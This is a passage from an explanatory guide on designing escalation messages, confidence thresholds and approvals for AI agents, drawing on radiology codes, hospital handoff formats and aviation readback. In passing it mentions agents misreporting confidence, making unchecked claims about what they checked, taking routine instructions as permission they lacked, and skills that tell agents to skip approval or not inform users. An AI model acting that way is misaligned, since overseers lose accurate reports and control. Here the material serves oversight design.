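| Medium | 4 | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Medium | 20 | 100 | 550 | 100 |
| High | 4 | 100 | 34 | 34 |
| High | 20 | 100 | 170 | 70 |

When $R$ is 4, the team needs a boundary inside "medium". When $R$ is 20, "medium" is fine, but a single "high" band wastes 30 units. A boundary at probability $b$ is in the right place only when $R=1/(1-b)$. The sample scale for likelihood terms has boundaries at 55%, 80% and 95%, which suit $R$ values of about 2.2, 5 and 20.

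More bands would reduce the waste but give overseers more terms to learn. It is easier to have software compare the agent's numerical estimate with the exact threshold and keep the bands for human readers.

### A separate code for severity

An agent that handles both newsletter settings and legal ownership needs more than one threshold. To avoid the shifting definitions of MARC's "high", a company can keep the likelihood scale fixed and report the stakes in a second code. For the records agent, it might look like this:

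| Severity | Example of an error | $R$ | Escalate when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong newsletter preference | 2 | below 50% |
| Moderate | Wrong postal address | 4 | below 75% |
| Serious | Wrong legal owner | 20 | below 95% |
| Critical | Deleting the last copy of a record | not used | any value |

The last row has no threshold because the team couldn't check one. If $R$ were 1,000, the agent would need to be 99.9% sure, and the team would need thousands of outcomes to check whether the agent's "99.9%" was accurate. The one-line rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats irreversible actions the same way.

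Software should look up the severity from the type of action, since an agent that misjudges its own accuracy may also misjudge the stakes. The software could still let the agent raise the level. For example, a change of address is normally of moderate severity, but it is more serious if the customer has just reported a stalker.

FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, lists a minimum for each of three codes used in emergency alerts to phones: the threat must be immediate or expected, extreme or severe, and observed or likely. "Likely" means a probability above 50%, so a 40% chance of an extreme disaster doesn't qualify, even though it may be worse on average than a 60% chance of a severe one. Fixed minimums are quick to apply and may suit messages that interrupt millions of people. When an agent is deciding whether to ask one overseer a question, it is better to weigh likelihood and severity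 together, because a small chance of a very serious error can justify taking five minutes of someone's time.

An unsure system can also run another check or use a stronger model, which is cheaper than asking a person. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes a system in which a small model proposes each action and a separate program estimates the chance that the action will fail. The action goes ahead if the chance is low, gets another check if it is moderate, and goes to a stronger model if it is high. The system requires more confidence for riskier actions.

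On 52 test tasks, this system took 2 wrong actions of the riskier kind while handing over 31% of the steps. The small model took 8 when it worked alone. The evidence is limited, however. In a longer test, the system completed 69% of 100 tasks, compared with 60% when it handed over the same share of steps at random, and that difference could be due to chance.

### BI-RADS

Fixed bands can work well when the stakes hardly vary. Radiologists who read breast scans use BI-RADS, a vocabulary from the American College of Radiology (ACR) that gives each category a likelihood of cancer and a recommended next step. The table is based on ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

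| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | none given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier scans |
| 1: Negative | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up in six months or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
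| 4C: High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6: Cancer already proven by biopsy | none given | Treatment, usually surgery |

The most important boundary is at 2%, where the advice changes from waiting to doing a biopsy. A doctor who skips the biopsy must be at least 98% sure there is no cancer, which corresponds to an $R$ of 50 in the formula. This comparison is rough, because a patient in category 3 returns for another scan and the delay may do little harm.

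Categories 4A, 4B and 4C all lead to a biopsy, but the distinction affects what doctors do afterwards. *How to improve your breast cancer program* explains that doctors expect a cancer in category 4C, so they know from the code to follow up those biopsies carefully. A benign result there might mean that the needle missed. The test that each code should produce a different response should therefore include the responses of later readers as well as the first.

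The subdivisions also make the radiologists' estimates easier to check. *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions* followed 419 suspicious findings on MRI scans. In category 4A, 14.2% of the findings were cancer, above the official limit of 10%, while the rates for 4B (41.2%) and 4C (77.2%) were within their bands. The excess in 4A had little effect on the decision to do a biopsy, since all of these patients were due to have one anyway. A similar error in category 3 would be more serious, because patients who needed a biopsy immediately would wait six months.

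When a term is tied to an action, people may choose the term to get the action. Under older editions of BI-RADS, a radiologist who wanted a biopsy for a "probably benign" finding might have to raise it to category 4. AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* (2014) reports that the fifth edition separated the two, so the radiologist could keep the accurate category and still recommend a biopsy. An AI agent likewise needs to be able to ask for a person's attention without changing the confidence it reports. If "low confidence" is the only way to get that attention, an agent that is 90% sure but has noticed something odd has to misreport its confidence or keep quiet.

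The 2025 edition also improved the "incomplete" category by splitting it into two codes, one for when the radiologist needs more imaging and one for when they need earlier scans, to reflect amended federal rules on mammography (ACR, 2025). A clinic can now tell from the code which to arrange. *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiologists should not use either code for a finding that already looks suspicious. An agent's NO ESTIMATE code needs a similar rule, or the agent could use it to delay an escalation that the evidence already justifies.

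### Instructions not to ask

A well-chosen threshold has no effect if another instruction tells the agent to carry on. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* looked for such instructions in 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub. About 88,000 skills, or one in seventeen, had at least one instruction that reduced human control. About 34% of these instructions used settings that suppress permission prompts, 27% told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16% told it not to stop.

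Most of these instructions probably exist for convenience. Someone tired of approving every step of a test run might add "proceed without asking", which is reasonable for the test. But 70.1% of the instructions had no condition attached, so an agent could load the same line while merging customer records. Adding "only during tests" would keep most of the convenience.

Riskier skills, those that ran system commands, installed software or used administrator rights, had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing these instructions, compared with skills that had a similar amount of text about oversight. Among the most widely copied passages, the most common type told agents to act without informing the user, which rules out reporting to the user as well as asking.

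Two existing security scanners did a poor job of finding the instructions that loosen oversight. The better one caught 46% of them, and only 27% of the passages it flagged were right. It also flagged some safeguards, such as "do not auto-approve". When the researchers gave their definitions to the language model behind the scanners, it caught 61% of the instructions, and 71% of its flags were right. The scanners had been looking for malicious code, and these instructions usually aren't malicious.

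The figure of one in seventeen is probably too low, because the researchers estimate that their search phrases caught only about a third of the relevant instructions. They also studied the text of the skills, not how agents responded to it. But if models follow explicit rules as reliably as they did in Pochampally's tests, many would probably follow these instructions too.

A company can search its installed skills for instructions not to ask for approval, but it shouldn't rely on finding them all. The threshold should be set in a controller outside the agent, like the one in Sato's design, which can hold a merge for approval even if the agent is following such an instruction.

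## Writing the escalation message

Once a controller has stopped the merge of the 312 accounts, the overseer has to decide what happens next. A reason code and a status aren't enough for that, because they don't include what the agent has already checked or the likely consequences of each option. Hospitals have a similar problem at every change of shift, when a doctor passes patients to a colleague who may never have met them. Transferring responsibility for a case, along with the information needed to carry on, is called a handoff.

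Hospitals have tried many handoff formats, but few have been studied much. McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, looked for evidence on 12 formats and found more than one study for only two, SBAR and I-PASS.

### SBAR

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Michael Leonard and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, adapted it for acute care, according to the Canadian hospital Toronto Rehab. Nurses often use it when they phone a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. The table follows an example from the *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017), by England's NHS Institute for Innovation and Improvement.

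| Slot | What the caller gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Who is calling, about whom, and what is wrong now | Mrs Taylor is suddenly short of breath, with an oxygen level of 88% |
| Background | The history the doctor needs | She is 69, came in three days ago with a chest infection and was doing well on antibiotics |
| Assessment | The evidence and what the caller thinks it means | She has chest pain and may have a blood clot in the lung |
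| Recommendation | A specific request and a time frame | Come immediately |

SBAR has four fixed fields, but each holds free text instead of terms from a closed list, so a careless caller could fill in all four and still be vague.

The recommendation is probably the most useful part of SBAR for an AI agent to copy. The guide warns against "hinting and hoping", where junior staff describe a problem and leave the doctor to work out that they want help. An agent that writes "There may be issues with a few accounts" makes the same mistake. *Implementing SBAR across a large multihospital health system* (PSNet, 2017) reports that an American hospital group had trouble getting staff to adopt SBAR, but that doctors were more likely to be able to make a decision when staff used it correctly.

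### I-PASS

I-PASS is for doctors taking over a whole list of patients. Only the first of its five slots uses a controlled vocabulary.

| Slot | What it holds | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How closely the patient needs watching | A fixed grade, usually "stable", "watcher" or "unstable" |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since and the current plan | Free text |
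| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Free text, as a list |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do if it does | Free text, ideally as "if this happens, do that" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor's restatement of the main points | Speech |

A "watcher" is a patient who seems all right but might get worse. The next doctor can use the grades to decide whom to visit first, before reading any summaries. The summaries hold details that no short list of codes could cover, and their contents can vary with the job. Harvard Medical School suggests that intensive care nurses and orthopaedic surgeons might include different facts under the same heading. A company could likewise require one set of facts for a records migration and another for a refund.

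An agent's form should require an explicit "none" when the action list or contingency plans would otherwise be blank. In the main study of I-PASS, researchers counted these slots as complete only if they had an entry or a statement that there was nothing to do or no problem to expect. A blank could mean that there was nothing to report or that the doctor forgot.

Using more slots doesn't have to take longer. In a simulation described in *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, practitioners passed on more information with Flex 11, a tool with 11 categories, without taking longer. But a simulation can't show whether a busy reader would have used the extra information.

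SBAR's request and I-PASS's severity grade and contingency plans are all useful in an escalation message, because the overseer needs to know what the agent is requesting, how urgent it is and what will happen if nobody acts.

### Errors before and after I-PASS

Starmer (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched patient records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

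| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harms per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harms per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Across the 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Both changes were statistically significant, while the small changes in unpreventable harm and handoff time were not. Doctors also became more likely to include each of the 14 written and spoken items the researchers tracked.

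These results are impressive, but the study had no control group, so anything else that improved at those hospitals over the same period could have reduced errors too. Starmer accepts that the design can't prove I-PASS caused the improvement, but argues that it is the most likely explanation, partly because unpreventable harm hardly changed. That makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier, but it doesn't rule out the effect of other safety work at the same hospitals.

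The results also varied between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine and rose slightly at two. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, over twice the rate at any of the others, and unusually high rates often fall without any intervention. Without the two high-rate hospitals, the combined rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, including the three without a significant fall in errors, so better messages did not reliably lead to fewer mistakes. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, barely changed.

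Even if I-PASS caused the whole improvement, the five headings may not account for most of it. They were one of seven components, along with a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, training for senior doctors, tools for observing handoffs and giving feedback, and a publicity campaign. Starmer says the study can't show which components mattered most. A company that copies only the headings into an agent's report may therefore not get the same improvement.

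### Later studies of I-PASS

A second study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), covered 32 hospitals and more kinds of doctor. Doctors in training reported how many of their recent patients had been harmed by a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and reports of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

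This study is weaker evidence than the first, even though it found a larger drop. Like the first, it compared results before and after hospitals introduced I-PASS. The doctors who reported the harm knew about the change, and only 58.6% of the surveys came back. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and had separate statisticians analyse the data.

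The study gives better evidence that training changes what doctors include. Among the spoken handoff sessions that senior doctors observed, the share that usually or always had all five elements rose from 20% at the start to 66% after months of coaching. For written handoffs, it rose from 10% to 74%.

Randomised trials are less encouraging. McCarthy and colleagues found two of I-PASS, both in intensive care, and neither showed a significant effect on patients. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* summarises one, in which staff felt better prepared for their shifts but patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on ventilators. In the other, staff in six children's units in Argentina followed the format more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without I-PASS.

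These trials may not be reason enough to give up on I-PASS, because length of stay depends on many things besides handoffs, and intensive care units may already be careful enough to catch most omissions. McCarthy and colleagues still rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as "moderate". But they raised it from "low" partly because they found the theory persuasive and similar methods have worked in fields such as air travel. A reader who gives those arguments less weight could reasonably rate the evidence "low".

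### Studies of SBAR

*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies with 26 measures of patient outcomes. Eight measures improved significantly, 11 improved but were not tested for statistical significance, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies as weak.

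The best evidence was for phone calls from nurses to doctors. In one hospital study, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions after nurses began using SBAR, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8. Both changes would be expected if nurses were getting help for their patients sooner, but this was another before-and-after comparison. A randomised trial in nursing homes found that patients on the blood thinner warfarin spent more time at a safe dose level when nurses used SBAR for their calls, but it found no significant reduction in harm from the drug.

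A German trial came closest to testing a form without accompanying training. Doctors in seven intensive care wards got brief instructions and a tablet with an extended version of SBAR. In the comparison periods, the tablet instead had a checklist about matters such as insurance and vaccinations. McCarthy and colleagues report no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions across 1,038 admissions. The pilot study could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a good form is enough without training.

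Researchers also often don't know whether staff used the format. McCarthy and colleagues describe a review of 28 SBAR studies in which large improvements in use occurred only in classrooms. Ten of those studies measured effects on patients, but none of the ten checked whether staff were following SBAR or communicating more clearly. When such a study finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether SBAR failed or staff ignored it.

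An AI agent's software can at least block a report with missing slots, though it can't ensure that the entries are good. Müller and colleagues also warn that adopting SBAR without good evidence could slow progress, because people stop working on a problem they think they have solved. A company could make the same mistake with an escalation form.

### Set phrases for raising concern

Hospitals also teach fixed phrases to people who need to challenge someone senior. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course developed by the US government, teaches three steps known as CUS:

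1. "I am concerned."
2. "I am uncomfortable."
3. "This is a safety issue."

The speaker gives a reason each time and moves to the next phrase if the other person doesn't respond. Staff who have taken the course should recognise the third phrase as a signal to stop and discuss the problem. A junior nurse doesn't have to invent a polite way to tell a surgeon to stop.

This is a sensible idea, but there is little direct evidence for it. The I-PASS workshop taught TeamSTEPPS skills, so set phrases might have contributed to the fall in errors, but the study didn't isolate their effect. The SBAR phone studies are also relevant because they involve nurses asking doctors for help, but they tested a format for the whole call.

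The NHS Institute for Innovation and Improvement gives nurses a phrase for when they can't explain what is wrong: "I'm not sure what the problem is, but I am worried". Without it, the assessment slot could discourage nurses from calling before they had a diagnosis. An agent's form needs something similar, perhaps a code such as CONCERN-UNEXPLAINED. Otherwise the agent will have to invent a reason or leave the problem out.

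CUS could also serve as a model for repeated warnings. For an agent, each step should have a definite effect:

| Code | What the software does |
|---|---|
| CONCERNED | Flags the item and lets the agent continue |
| UNCOMFORTABLE | Pauses the item and asks the overseer |
| SAFETY | Stops all changes and contacts a second person |

An agent might choose SAFETY too often, so the team should check how many of these warnings were justified. Software can apply the steps for missed deadlines without relying on the model's judgement. For example, it can contact the second person if nobody has answered an UNCOMFORTABLE report after an hour.

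### The full message for the 312 accounts

Suppose the agent has learned a little more about the disputed accounts. Most of them came from a company that its employer bought in 2024. The agent also merged nine of the accounts before it noticed the pattern, and a technician can restore those nine only until tonight's backup. Its message might look like this:

```
TYPE:             ESCALATION
SEVERITY:         SERIOUS (wrong legal owner)
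REASON:           CONFLICTING-RECORDS
ITEMS AFFECTED:   312 accounts (9 merged, 303 not merged)
STATUS:           PAUSED for these accounts; others continue
DECISION NEEDED:  HOLD / SKIP / MERGE
ANSWER BY:        20:00 today (backup at 22:00)

FOUND
The old and new systems list different owners for 312
accounts. Of these, 240 came from the company we bought in
2024. I merged 9 before I noticed the pattern.

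TRIED
I compared names, addresses and payments in both systems. I have not seen the signed contracts, because I have no access to the archive. I have not contacted any customers.

LIKELIHOOD
71% that my best guess for an account is right (range
65-77%). Staff found 142 of 200 earlier guesses correct.

OPTIONS
HOLD (recommended): A technician restores the 9. Staff check
  all 312, which takes about 26 hours. Until then they can
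  read these accounts but not change them. The team that
  handled the 2024 purchase may be able to settle 240 at once.
SKIP: A technician restores the 9. I finish the migration
  without the 312. Staff keep using the old system for them.
MERGE: I use my best guesses. About 90 accounts get the wrong
  owner, possibly many more because 240 may share one cause.
  Repairs after the backup take about 150 hours.

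IF NOBODY ANSWERS
At 20:00 the controller asks the on-call technician to
restore the 9. All 312 stay on hold. At 09:00 tomorrow the
controller asks the records manager for a decision.
```

The first block contains fixed terms, numbers and times. The text below it follows a fixed order, but the agent chooses the wording. Software should fill in as much of the first block as it can, including the deadline, which here is two hours before the backup. The agent has to write most of FOUND and TRIED, because nobody writing a list of codes could anticipate the purchase of a company.

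The time estimates use the earlier figures of five minutes to check an account and 100 minutes to repair one after the backup. An overseer who saw only "HOLD / SKIP / MERGE" might pick MERGE to avoid 26 hours of checking, without realising that it would probably lead to about 150 hours of repairs.

SBAR puts the request last, which works in a short phone call because the doctor hears the whole message. An overseer with forty messages waiting may read only the first few lines, so the requested decision and its deadline belong there.

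The agent should state under TRIED what it has not done as well as what it has. "I compared both systems" could sound like a thorough search without the next sentence, which shows that nobody has looked at the contracts. Once the overseer knows this, they may be able to find someone who can open the archive in ten minutes.

The recommendation is more debatable. It saves time and makes the agent commit itself, but a busy overseer may accept it without reading the other options. Listing the consequences of each option reduces this risk a little, because the overseer can see the downsides of the option the agent prefers. If the agent has no good reason to prefer an option, it should say so.

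If the overseer doesn't reply, the system should do as little as possible that staff can't later undo. UpFormat's default of inviting the top two job candidates is reasonable because an unwanted interview does little harm. If MERGE were the default here, silence from an overseer who was off sick could count as approval of 90 wrong owners.

One way to test the message is to show it to a colleague who knows nothing about the migration. If they have to ask a question before they can choose, the answer probably belongs in the message. This version takes a minute or two to read, which is fine for a serious decision about 312 accounts but too long for one wrong postal address. For minor cases, the first block and a sentence of explanation may be enough.

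### Where agents differ from clinicians

I-PASS may help agents less than doctors, because much of its purpose is to prevent omissions. If a doctor forgets to mention an allergy at the end of a shift, the next doctor may not learn of it, whereas an agent can attach its whole log to the message. But an overseer won't read 4,000 lines to find out whether the agent searched the archive, so the agent still has to pick out what matters for the decision and link each claim to the relevant part of the log.

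The agent also stays available to answer questions and carry out the decision, whereas a doctor who hands over a ward goes home. The nurse who phones about Mrs Taylor is a closer comparison, because she stays with the patient and acts on what the doctor tells her. The evidence on SBAR phone calls is therefore probably more relevant to escalation than the evidence on shift changes, even though the shift-change studies are larger.

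The biggest difference is that an agent has no professional responsibility to pass on. McCarthy and colleagues quote a definition of a handoff as a way to transfer information "along with authority and responsibility". When one doctor hands a patient over to another, the second becomes responsible for the patient. The company is responsible for the 312 accounts before and after the agent's message, whether or not anyone reads it. A company shouldn't treat a record that the system sent an escalation at 16:10 as proof that the overseer accepted the decision, especially if the system sent them forty others that afternoon.

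A clinician who lies about having checked something can lose their job or licence. An agent faces no such penalty, so the overseer has less reason to trust it when it reports "I compared both systems". Software should confirm from the log that the agent opened both sets of records, and mark the claim as unconfirmed if it can't.

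## Confirming that each side has understood

An overseer who reads the message about the 312 accounts might reply "go ahead", probably meaning the recommended option, HOLD. But the agent was merging accounts when the controller stopped it, so it could take the reply as permission to continue merging, or as referring only to the rest of the migration. If it picks the wrong meaning, about 90 accounts may get the wrong owner, even though the message was clear and the overseer read it.

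Pilots and air traffic controllers have to prevent misunderstandings like this all day, often over a poor radio connection. They repeat important instructions back to each other and reserve a few words for emergencies.

### How readback works

Readback has three steps:

1. The controller names the aircraft and gives an instruction, such as to descend to 3,000 feet.
2. The pilot repeats the altitude, along with the aircraft's call sign (its name on the radio).
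3. The controller compares the repetition with the instruction. If the pilot said 2,000 feet, the controller corrects the number and listens for a new repetition.

A wrong repetition is a readback error, and a controller who doesn't notice it has made a hearback error. Readback can also expose a controller's slip of the tongue, because the controller hears the wrong number a second time. It can't show whether 3,000 feet was a sensible altitude.

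In the United States, controllers have a firmer duty than pilots to confirm instructions. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* notes that, under official guidance, pilots "should" read back altitudes, headings and runways, but controllers must make sure that readbacks are correct. AI systems could be designed on the same principle, with the overseer's side, including its software, responsible for checking what the agent repeats.

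### Words that carry duties

A few radio calls have agreed meanings under international rules, and each tells the controller what to do.

| Call | What the pilot means | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| MAYDAY | The aircraft is in grave danger and needs help immediately | Puts it ahead of all other traffic |
| PAN PAN | The situation is urgent, but the aircraft doesn't need immediate help | Puts it ahead of everything except a MAYDAY |
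| MINIMUM FUEL | The aircraft has to land at its chosen airport, and more delay could use up part of its final reserve | Tells the pilot about any expected delay, but doesn't yet give priority |
| MAYDAY FUEL | The aircraft will land with less than its final reserve | Treats the flight as an emergency |

The duties make these calls more useful than an ordinary phrase like "we're low on fuel", which leaves the controller to work out how serious the problem is and what the pilot wants. Having two separate fuel calls also lets a pilot warn the controller early without declaring an emergency.

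### Avianca Flight 52

On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 from Colombia ran out of fuel on its way to New York's Kennedy airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the radio and cockpit conversations in its accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

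Controllers had told the crew to circle on three occasions because of bad weather, for a total of 77 minutes. At 20:44, when a controller told them to expect more delay, the first officer said "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long they could wait and which other airport they could use. The first officer answered that they could wait about five minutes and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston.

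A second controller was listening in but missed part of the answer about Boston because he had just started phoning a colleague. He passed on the five-minute limit but not the fact that the aircraft had nowhere else to go. The aircraft was soon on its way to Kennedy, but the next controllers handled it routinely and had it fly another full circle. In the cockpit, the flight engineer said the controllers were "giving us priority".

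The first attempt to land failed at about 21:23. The captain told the first officer to "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer repeated the controller's heading and added that they were running out of fuel, and the controller replied "okay". The captain then asked the first officer twice whether he had passed the message on, and both times he said he had, but he never used the word "emergency" on the radio. When a controller proposed a 15-mile loop and asked if that was fine for their fuel, he said "I guess so", and the engines began to fail six minutes later.

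Readback worked as usual for headings and altitudes, which the first officer kept repeating, but nobody repeated the crew's own message back to them. If a controller had asked, "You have five minutes of fuel and can't reach Boston. Are you declaring an emergency?", the crew would have had to say yes or no. Inside the cockpit, the captain similarly learned that the first officer had sent a message, but not what it contained.

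### Was the wording to blame?

The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew, for managing the fuel badly and failing to tell controllers about the emergency in time. It also listed contributing causes: the crew hadn't used the airline's dispatch system for help during the flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had managed the traffic poorly, and pilots and controllers lacked "standardized understandable terminology" for low fuel. Albright, who wrote a case study of the crash for other pilots, notes that the crash would not have happened if the crew had landed on the first approach.

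People who blame the terminology can point to "priority", which the first officer seems to have meant as a plea for urgent help. The controllers took the aircraft out of its holding pattern, which was a reasonable reading of the word. "Running out of fuel" is more alarming, but it doesn't indicate how soon.

Language probably mattered too. The first officer spoke to controllers in English and repeated their instructions to his colleagues in Spanish, and the captain several times asked what a controller had said. The NTSB raised the English proficiency of foreign crews as a safety issue. A later FAA report, *The ICAO English Language Proficiency Rating Scale Applied to Enroute Voice Communication*, named language proficiency as a factor in 66 of 90 communication problems, though that doesn't establish what happened on this flight.

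The best argument for blaming the crew is that the captain chose the right word, but the first officer replaced it with a weaker phrase. A better list of terms would not have prevented that. An AI agent could make the same mistake by describing a SERIOUS problem as "some issues". Software should therefore set the code wherever it can measure the problem. For example, if the agent has merged accounts that staff can't restore after 22:00, the software can raise the urgency as that time approaches, whatever words the agent chooses.

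### How many errors readback catches

Four studies funded by the FAA counted errors in recordings of ordinary flights. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft flying between airports, and *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered aircraft arriving at and leaving the area around an airport. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) again covered flights between airports, using recordings from 2016.

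| Setting | Controller messages | Readback errors | Errors that controllers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| Airport towers, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Arrivals and departures, 1996 | 9,409 | about 1% of readbacks | about 60% |
| Between airports, 2016 | 1,169 | 9 | 7 (78%) |

Pilots rarely repeated an instruction wrongly, but controllers missed a substantial share of the errors. In the three studies that give exact counts, controllers caught 43 of 55 errors, or 78%. The percentages for single studies are rough because each is based on so few errors.

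In the 1993 study, long messages, those with five or more pieces of information, made up 4% of the total but 26% of the readback errors. Cardosi suggests that two short messages may work better than one long one. An overseer, unlike software, might forget the fifth item on a list, so a confirmation screen should show only what matters for the decision.

Pilots also sometimes answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used. This happened in just under 1% of messages in each of the three studies from the 1990s, and more than half of these mismatches went uncorrected. An overseer with forty open requests could similarly approve the wrong one, so every reply should include the number of the request it answers.

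These counts don't prove that readback prevents accidents. The studies compared what controllers said with what pilots repeated, and an hour-long tape often doesn't show what the aircraft did next. A pilot could repeat "3,000 feet" correctly and still set the wrong altitude.

### Six possible replies

The overseer's replies need fixed meanings as much as the agent's requests do. In Sato's HEM design, the controller accepts only six decisions from a person and rejects anything else, including "go ahead", as invalid.

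| Decision | Meaning | Example for the 312 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | Take the action you asked to take | Merge all 312 using the agent's best guesses |
| APPROVE_WITH_CONSTRAINTS | Take it, but within these limits | Merge only the accounts on a list |
| REDIRECT | Take this other action instead | Restore the 9 merged accounts |
| DEFER | I need more time | Keep the accounts on hold for another hour |
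| TERMINATE | End the session and withdraw the agent's authority | Stop the whole migration |
| APPROVE_WITH_PAYMENT | Continue with a bigger budget | Not available here |

The last one is valid only when the agent is short of budget. Sato also lets each person use DEFER only once per request, and they can't extend the time by more than the original limit. TERMINATE requires a written reason.

The list oddly has no simple "no". A seventh decision, DENY, exists only for requests to clarify or confirm an action before the agent takes it, and Sato hasn't settled whether it should be a full decision type. Without DENY, an overseer who wants to refuse the merge but let the rest of the migration continue would have to use REDIRECT and think of an alternative action. Someone in a hurry might choose TERMINATE instead and stop far more work than they intended. A company that borrows this list should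 let overseers use DENY for any request.

After a person approves an action in HEM, the controller still checks it against written policy, which takes precedence if it forbids the action. Each decision works only once. If someone resends an approval after the controller has acted on it, the controller rejects it and records the attempt.

### From "go ahead" to a bounded approval

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given. Fixed replies alone won't prevent this, because APPROVE can be as vague as "go ahead" if the request is vague. The approval also has to identify what the agent may do, which records it may change and when the permission ends.

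Suppose the overseer phones the team that handled the 2024 purchase and learns that the new system has the right owner for all 240 accounts from that company. The overseer now wants to merge those and keep the other 72 on hold. The approval might look like this:

```
REPLY TO:     request 118
DECISION:     APPROVE_WITH_CONSTRAINTS
ACTION:       merge
ACCOUNTS:     the 240 on the attached list
OWNER:        the name in the new system
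FIRST:        a technician restores the 9 merged accounts
NOT ALLOWED:  changes to the other 72 accounts;
              contact with customers
FINISH BY:    21:00 today
```

The overseer shouldn't have to type all this. The software can offer the group of 240 as a choice, attach the account numbers and suggest a finishing time that leaves an hour for checks before the backup. It should then show the consequences in a sentence: "You are approving changes to 240 accounts, which nobody can undo after 22:00." Reading this is the overseer's half of the readback, and an overseer who thought they were approving HOLD would probably notice the mistake. For a serious decision, the software could also ask them to enter the number of accounts, because people can click "OK" without reading.

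In HEM, an expiry time controls when an action may start, not when it must finish. If the agent submits all 240 merges as one action at 20:59, they could still be running when the backup begins. The company can avoid this by setting a finishing time as well, or by treating each merge as a separate action.

A company may later want to prove what the overseer approved. Sato notes that the overseer's digital signature covers the decision and the request number, but not the details of the action. Anyone relying on the approval must also check the controller's signature on the original request and confirm that the request describes the action in question.

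### Comparing the permission with the plan

Before it acts, the agent should restate what it may do. Copying the approval word for word shows almost nothing about whether the agent understood it. When a pilot repeats an altitude, the controller learns that the pilot heard it correctly over a noisy radio and remembered it. Text normally arrives intact, and a language model can copy it without using it. Lennertz and colleagues similarly note that written messages to pilots rule out readback errors but can still be wrong or misread.

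Asking the agent for something that the approval doesn't contain is more useful. The agent could give the expected length of the job or the number of accounts that will still be on hold at 21:00. That number should be 72, so if the agent answers "none", it has probably misunderstood the limits.

Even an accurate restatement of the approval doesn't show what the agent will do, because the agent may have written its merge script before the overseer replied and never updated it. The table compares the approval with both the agent's restatement and its queued actions.

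| Approval | Agent's restatement | Planned actions | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 240 accounts on the list | "240 accounts" | Merge 312 accounts | Block the other 72 |
| Owner from the new system | "The new system's owner" | Use the agent's best guesses | Block |
| Finish by 21:00 | "By 21:00" | Start a 40-minute batch at 20:50 | Block |
| No contact with customers | "I won't contact customers" | Use a merge tool that emails customers about new owners | Ask the overseer |

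Every row shows a correct restatement followed by a wrong plan. Software can catch the first three problems by comparing account numbers, owners and times, without a model's judgment. The last is harder to catch because the email is a side effect of the tool, so someone must already have recorded what the tool does.

HEM includes a check of this kind. The agent declares what it intends to do, and the controller compares this with the action the agent then requests. If they differ, the controller blocks the action and shows a person both versions, along with the alternatives the agent considered. But an agent that declares only "merge accounts" could request almost any merge without a mismatch, so the controller should also compare requests with what the overseer approved. The controller can't block actions that don't pass through it, so the agent shouldn't have another way to change the records.

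### Delay and habit

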